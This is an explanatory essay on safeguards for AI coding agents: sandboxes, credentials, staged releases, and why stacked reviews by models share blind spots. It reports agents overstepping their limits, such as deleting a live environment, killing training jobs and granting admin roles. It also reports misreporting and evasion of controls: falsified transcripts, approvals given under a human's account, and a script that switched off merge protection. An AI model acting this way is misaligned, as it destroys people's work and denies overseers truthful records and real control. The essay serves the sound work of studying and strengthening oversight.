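In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding tool Kiro had been involved in a 13-hour disruption at the company's cloud business in December 2025. Engineers had let Kiro make changes, and it deleted and recreated the environment it was working on. Amazon replied that the disruption affected one service in one region and was caused by user error rather than AI. An engineer's account had broader permissions than intended, and Amazon said the same could have happened with any developer tool. It began requiring a colleague's review before anyone gets access to live systems.

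Amazon is right that the permissions made the damage possible, but the agent may still be at fault, because a careful engineer with the same permissions might not have deleted the environment. The two explanations suggest different remedies. Narrower permissions would limit what any tool could do, while a better agent would make fewer bad choices with whatever permissions it has.

Anthropic describes three cases in which its classifier blocked agents working for its own staff. A sandbox might have prevented the first, but probably not the others:

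| What the agent tried to do | What a sandbox could have done |
|---|---|
| Publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed | Blocked the site, unless someone had already allowed it for other work |
| Stop processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and delete jobs that were training models on hundreds of processors | Little, if the task required a connection to that system |
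| Assign a role with full administrative control when the request was for read-only access to billing | Little, if the task required a connection to the service that assigns roles |

Anthropic chose these examples to show the classifier working, so they aren't evidence of how often it succeeds. They do show why a list of allowed addresses is a crude control. The connection that lets an agent inspect a training job may also let it delete the job, and the sandbox's proxy usually can't distinguish the two requests.

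The credential often matters more than the sandbox in these cases. In another session that OpenAI replayed, a model found that a resource was missing and began exploring other live machines without a good reason. It got into machines belonging to the employee it was working for, but the limits on that employee's access stopped it from getting into other employees' machines.

### Code that leaves the sandbox

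Even a perfect sandbox with no unnecessary credentials protects the shop only until the refund function is merged and deployed. The function then runs on the shop's servers with a real payment key, which it needs to issue refunds. If it pays some customers twice or issues refunds without checking who is calling, it will do so with valid access.

Running the function in a sandbox first doesn't solve this. The operating system can detect whether a program opened a forbidden file, but not whether a customer was entitled to a $20 refund. A correct refund and a duplicate one use the same key and connect to the same address. Distinguishing them requires knowing what the shop owes the customer, so that check has to come from the specification, the tests and the reviewer.

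People who favor sandboxes can reply to this criticism that a sandbox is only meant to limit damage, and that the same principle can apply after the merge. The shop could give the refund function a payment key that can only refund orders, and cap the total it may pay out each day. The agent that wrote the function would have a separate key for the payment company's test service, so even a badly confused agent couldn't send real money.

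Backups would have made the loss of the order table much less serious, provided the agent's credentials didn't let it delete them too. The shop could have restored the previous night's copy and, if the database kept a log of changes, recovered most of the day's orders. But restoring a backup can't bring back money already sent to a customer or make a stolen key secret again.

With a staged release, the shop would first give the function to a few support workers. Suppose the shop issues 500 refunds a day, averaging $40, and the function pays 2% of them twice. A full release would lose $400 a day, or $12,000 if the accounts team took 30 days to notice. If the first workers handled 5% of refunds, the loss over the same period would be $600. However, the team might take longer to notice, because there would be one duplicate every two days instead of ten a day. A staged release also has to limit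 who can call the function on the server, not just who sees the button.

This reply is a convincing defense of sandboxes, but it also means accepting that they can't replace checks on the code. A daily cap limits how much the shop loses to a faulty function, but it doesn't make any individual refund correct. Similarly, Replit and Amazon responded by narrowing or controlling access to live systems, which reduces what a bad decision can destroy. A task that requires live access still depends on the agent or a person making the right decision.

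### What incident data would settle

Public incidents can show that each kind of failure happens, but not which kind is most common. A dramatic sandbox escape gets more attention than many developers each losing an afternoon's work with permission prompts turned off. Companies also choose which near misses to publish.

According to The Decoder, METR thinks investigators should establish which models were involved, under what conditions, which safeguards were active and how the agent's reasoning developed. METR also thinks they should look for causes in the model's training and ask whether the planned fixes address them. To judge sandboxes, investigators would also need to report whether the damaging action crossed a limit or stayed within it, whose credentials the agent used, and how much the owner could restore.

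With enough such reports, companies could tell where to focus their effort. If most of the damage happened with the limits off, safer defaults would probably help more than stronger virtual machines. Frequent escapes would justify better isolation. If most of the damage happened within the limits, companies would do better to narrow the agents' credentials and check their work more carefully.

Evaluating a sandbox requires the number of sessions as well as the number of incidents. Suppose a company records 30 serious incidents in 900,000 sessions without a sandbox and 10 in 100,000 sessions with one. The sandboxed sessions have fewer incidents but a higher rate, one in 10,000 compared with one in 30,000. That wouldn't prove that sandboxes cause harm, because developers may save them for long, unattended or risky jobs. To measure the sandbox's effect, the company would have to compare similar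 tasks or, better, randomly assign low-risk projects to stricter and looser limits. It would also have to record how often developers switched the stricter limits off.

The records must be reliable, and the July incident gives some reason for concern. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, making it appear that they had run different commands. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two may have examined different records or defined tampering differently. Either way, investigators shouldn't rely on the agent's transcript alone. For the shop, the database's own log and the payment company's records would be better evidence of what an agent did, as long as the agent couldn't edit them.

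## Whether several safeguards fail together

No single safeguard covers every harm, so nearly everyone recommends using several. The dispute is about combining safeguards that are meant to catch the same faults. A second or third check helps only if it catches faults that the others miss. One model, or several from one family, may write the specification, the code, the tests and the review, in which case the checks may all miss the same faults.

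### How miss rates combine

If checks fail independently, their miss rates multiply. Three checks that each miss 24% of faults would together miss 0.24 × 0.24 × 0.24, or 1.4%.

Now suppose that every check overlooks the same share *c* of the faults, perhaps because those faults break a rule that nobody wrote down. Each check also misses a share *m* of the remaining faults, independently of the others. Together, *n* checks then miss

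*c* + (1 − *c*)*m*ⁿ

If *c* is 5% and *m* is 20%, each check alone misses 5% + 95% × 20% = 24%. Three checks together miss 5% + 95% × 0.8% = 5.8%, about four times the 1.4% obtained by multiplying their individual miss rates.

| Number of checks | Missed if independent | Missed if they share the 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 24% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 8.8% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 5.2% |
| 10 | Under 0.0001% | 5.0% |

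Three linked checks do only as well as two independent ones, and adding more cannot bring the total below 5%. With three linked checks, halving *m* to 10% would lower the total only to 5.1%, while cutting *c* to 2% would lower it to 2.8%.

The company A Place for Mom has a ten-stage review pipeline of several agents, according to AAIF's *Code is cheap proof is the bottleneck*. If the stages shared blind spots as in the table, the last seven would remove less than one percentage point of the faults. The team merged 81% of its pull requests, but that rate doesn't show how much the stages overlap.

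Real faults don't divide this neatly into those that every check misses and those that each misses by chance. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a more general formula for two checks. If their miss rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, then both miss

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The 8.8% in the table corresponds to a correlation of only 0.17, so even a correlation this low can increase by half the share of faults that both checks miss.

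### Separately written programs with the same bugs

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams separately write versions of the same program, and the system uses the output that most of the versions agree on. The system should be very reliable if the versions fail independently.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple missile-defense system, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

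Of the 27 programs, 23 passed more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when only about 126 such tests would be expected if the programs failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and programs from different universities failed together. Several programmers, for instance, had overlooked one of the two ways three points can form a straight line.

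Knight and Leveson concluded only that the method might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless. They had tested one small program, written mostly by people with little professional experience. Some proponents of the method objected, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had misdescribed the work.

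In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with agents. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the first 200 tests. Two or more of these 48 failed together on 429 of the million further tests, against a predicted 115. In the most common shared mistake, many agents drew the circle through three points when the specification needed the smallest circle containing them. This mistake appeared across companies and languages.

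Voting still reduced the average number of failed tests, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. However, the groups that failed any tests failed about 416 on average, close to the maximum of 419 for any group. Voting had removed nearly all the individual mistakes but not the shared one. Three versions of the shop's refund function would probably behave similarly, and might all send a voucher's value to the card.

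### Errors that language models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. Two models from Google and Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models overlapped more in their errors.

Overlapping errors limit what a majority vote can achieve. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Code review can make better use of a single correct reviewer, because one who demonstrates a bug is enough to stop a merge. But if any reviewer can block a change, a false alarm from any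 of them can also block correct code.

*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) tested five models as code reviewers on 150 samples. Combining a second model's findings with the first's added false alarms but few new bugs. None of the five found anything in 19 samples, or about 13%. Stronger reviewers would probably find some of the bugs in those samples, so the 13% applies to these five models and is not a permanent limit.

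### Models that review their own family's code

Trębacz and colleagues tested OpenAI's automated reviewer, which uses the same underlying model as Codex, on known bugs from the company's own code. It consistently found a smaller share of the bugs in Codex-written code than in human-written code.

Shared blind spots could explain this, but the bugs in Codex's code may have been harder to find. The test may also understate the problem, because it used bugs that an earlier automated reviewer had found and so left out any that both generations of the reviewer would miss. However, OpenAI reports that fewer merged changes have needed bug fixes afterward, which suggests that review by the same model still prevents some faults.

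A model can also be too lenient because it is reviewing code in the same conversation where it wrote it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models rate the correctness of their own patches. When a model rated them in a fresh session, a randomly chosen working patch outscored a randomly chosen broken one about 99% of the time. When it rated each patch in the same response that produced it, the figure fell to 89%. Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect by itself.

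Starting a new session is an easy fix, but it may not always help much. In Song's *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), reviews in a fresh session did only slightly better than reviews in the original one, and the difference could be due to chance.

### One misreading in the code and the tests

Agarwal and colleagues point out that developers can draft a specification in conversation with the agent that will implement it. If the shop's agent mistakes "refund" for store credit, the specification, the code and the tests can all repeat the mistake. An automated reviewer that compares the code with the specification would then find nothing wrong, and a proof checker would accept a proof that they match.

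An error can also spread from the code to the specification, which defeats the purpose of verification. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) reports that some models, when given an incorrect program along with the requirements, wrote formal specifications that matched the mistake, so the verifier accepted the program. The faulty program failed the specification much more often.

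Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, measured how the information used to write tests affects the final code. One model wrote small functions from short descriptions, a second model wrote tests for them, and the first model repaired whatever failed. The researchers then checked the result against hidden, hand-written tests. In one version, the second model received only the description and an instruction to cover invalid inputs and edge cases. In the other, it also received the full specification, and the final code was correct 38 percentage points more often.

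Even eight separate test suites written without the specification fell far short of closing the gap, as the formula predicts when every check lacks the same information. In another comparison, a tester that planned its cases without the specification caught 2 of 30 bugs, while one given the specification as a plain paragraph caught 27.

Haeri and Ghelichi wrote most of the tasks themselves and chose descriptions that left out rules, so the gain would be smaller when a request already states the rules. The specification made no difference on well-specified algorithmic problems. But the shop's one-line refund instruction is the kind of request they studied.

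### A clean review that people rely on

A person and a model can miss the same faults even if they have different blind spots, because a clean report from the model can lead the person to skim. Suppose the model misses 30% of faults and a person reading carefully would catch half of those, so together they miss 15%. If the person skims and catches only a tenth of the faults the model missed, together they miss 27%, which is only slightly better than the model alone.

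The evidence that this happens is mostly testimony, including OpenAI's warning about over-reliance. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) surveyed the two engineers at Bashi AI, a London start-up where he is technical lead. One of them has agents read the changes, run the tests and draft the review. The engineer then checks their findings and decides whether to approve, usually after reading "a good part of the diff, but not every line". Someone who works this way can reject a false alarm but may overlook a fault that the agents missed.

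### An approval that an agent supplied

A team can also lose a check without noticing when an agent performs it under a person's name. Manji examined twelve weeks of work at Bashi AI as the company prepared for an audit of its software change controls. From October 3, 2026, every change to the main branch needed a passing test run and an approval from an account other than the author's. All 263 merges after that, excluding routine bot updates, met the rule, but 71 of them (27%) were approved only by an agent using Manji's account.

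In at least 57 of the 71 cases, an agent had also worked on the change. GitHub recorded each as an ordinary approval by the technical lead, so an auditor would have thought two people were involved when both may have been agents.

Manji made some of the decisions on the 71 changes and had an agent pass them on, but left others to agents and kept no record of which were which, so it's unclear how many changes went in without a human decision. The study covers one company with an engineering team of three, and Manji both directed the agents and wrote the study. Still, the case shows that a rule requiring a second account doesn't ensure that a second person is involved.

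The agents could also change the rule itself. Before October 3, one script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged a change and restored the setting ten seconds later. In another incident, a merge script misread the test results and recorded four changes as passing when they hadn't, while the rule that would have blocked them was off.

### Different models, or different evidence

The obvious remedy is to have another company's model review the code. Monperrus's *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents will replace human inspection, but accepts that a model may miss the kinds of vulnerability it tends to write. The paper proposes requiring several independent reviewers, possibly based on different models, to all agree before a merge.

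Pairing models from different families seems to give only limited protection against shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models from five families judge whether statements were true, and also read the models' judgments from their internal activity. With one method of reading that activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted as true fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

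The formula for two checks shows that improving each check slightly can reduce joint misses more than making the checks less correlated. If each misses 24%, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces their joint misses from 12.3% to 10.5%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but improving each check so that it misses 20% reduces them to 9.8%.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on 116 programming problems. The reviewer read a draft and wrote the final program, but couldn't run code.

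| Author of the draft | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% correct | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% correct | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5's drafts improved with either reviewer, and somewhat more with Claude. But when GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's drafts, it fixed three wrong programs and broke 13 correct ones. A reviewer that only comments would do less damage, because the author could ignore its mistakes.

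Song's experiment used 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude had written. Two Claude reviews found 42.7% of the errors, while one review each by Claude and GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. The mixed pair did not find significantly more than two GPT-5.4 reviews did, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. Song couldn't fully verify the records of the Claude reviews.

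Giving each check different evidence may work better than changing the model. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) cites an experiment that compared the two approaches. When models read the same evidence and voted, they approved 62.9% of risky proposals, while checks that drew on independent sources approved 22.9%. Similarly, an engineer at Bashi AI said that review mattered when it tested a change "against something outside the diff", such as boundary values. For the refund function, a check could compare the payment company's records with what the function reports.

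### Tests and specifications from outside the agent

Hidden tests stop an agent from tailoring its code to them, but if the same agent wrote the tests, they don't correct its misreading of the specification. At StrongDM, the software factory that banned human review, people design the specifications and curate the test scenarios, according to Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?*. That human contribution probably matters as much as hiding the tests.

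Haeri and Ghelichi's result is the best evidence for giving testers a specification that doesn't come from the code's author. But every later check then inherits the specification's mistakes. If the shop's support manager forgets about gift vouchers, the code, the tests and the review will all leave them out. A second person who writes a few acceptance criteria without reading the specification could catch some of these omissions.

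### Controls that agents can't edit or satisfy

Bashi AI's records support enforcing rules in software. Between September 28 and October 2, when agents were switching the protection off for individual merges, 41 of 59 merges had both a prior approval and a passing test run. Once the protection stayed on, all 263 merges to the main branch had both. Written instructions are weaker. The agent in Abdo and Brom's study ignored most of its own stop signals. Software fully enforced only three of the 45 standing corrections that Bashi AI had written for its agents.

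But the 71 approvals met an enforced rule, so a control has to be something the agent can neither switch off nor satisfy by itself. Manji proposes giving agents their own accounts, counting only approvals from a listed group of people, and letting only people change the protection settings. Separate accounts aren't enough, because on GitHub an account that can open a pull request can also review one. The company hadn't yet tested these proposals when Manji wrote the study.

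### Where to spend people's attention

People can't read everything, so several teams want to reserve their attention for plans and risky changes. Reviewing the plan could stop a misunderstanding before it spreads to the code and tests. Claude Code's users often reject plans, but this doesn't show how many errors they catch.

The main reason to reserve human review for risky changes is that it gives the reviewer more time for each one. A reviewer with ten hours for 100 changes can spend six minutes on each. If ten of them affect payments, the reviewer could spend an hour on each of those and leave the other 90 to automated checks. This works only if the risky changes are easy to identify. Letting the agent identify them would create another way for the safeguards to fail together, because an agent that doesn't realize its change affects refunds won't flag it for review. A fixed rule, such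 as human review for anything in the payment folder, avoids this problem but misses risky code elsewhere.

### Measuring the overlap with planted faults

A team can measure how much its own checks overlap by planting faults and running every check on each fault separately, with no access to the other checks' results. Planted faults can also be used to measure what human reviewers catch.

The faults should come from the team's past incidents and bug fixes. If a model invents them, it will probably choose kinds that models recognize, and the safeguards' failures will appear to overlap less than they do. Some faults should go into the specification instead of the code, to test whether any later safeguard catches a wrong requirement.

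Suppose the shop plants 200 faults. Its automated reviewer misses 60 and its human reviewers miss 80. Independence predicts that both would miss 30% × 40% = 12%, or 24 faults, but they actually miss 44. The shop can then try possible third checks on those 44:

| Possible third check | Caught of all 200 | Caught of the 44 | Still missed by all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model as reviewer | 150 | 9 | 35 (17.5%) |
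| Tests based on the support manager's criteria | 90 | 26 | 18 (9%) |

The second model has a much higher catch rate overall, but the tests are the better addition because they catch more of what the others miss.

Separate runs can't reveal whether people read less carefully after a clean automated review. That still takes the randomized trial described earlier.

The shop should also spread the faults across many changes. It learns less from five faults in one difficult file than from five in different files, because a reviewer who misunderstands that file may miss all five. *We Fixed the Scorer First* describes a planted-fault study in which one result was retracted after correcting for this kind of clustering.

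Gorbett and colleagues suggest an easier test that needs no planted faults. The shop could ask two models whether only support staff can issue refunds, and separately whether a customer can. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share an error whatever the code does, because the two answers contradict each other. The test misses cases where both models are consistently wrong, so it gives only a minimum for the number of shared errors.

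Planting faults can't prove that a miss rate is very low. With 200 faults, the 22% that both reviewers missed is accurate to within about six percentage points. If the full set of checks caught all 200, the true miss rate could still be as high as 1.5%. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no feasible amount of testing can show that separately written versions of life-critical software fail independently.
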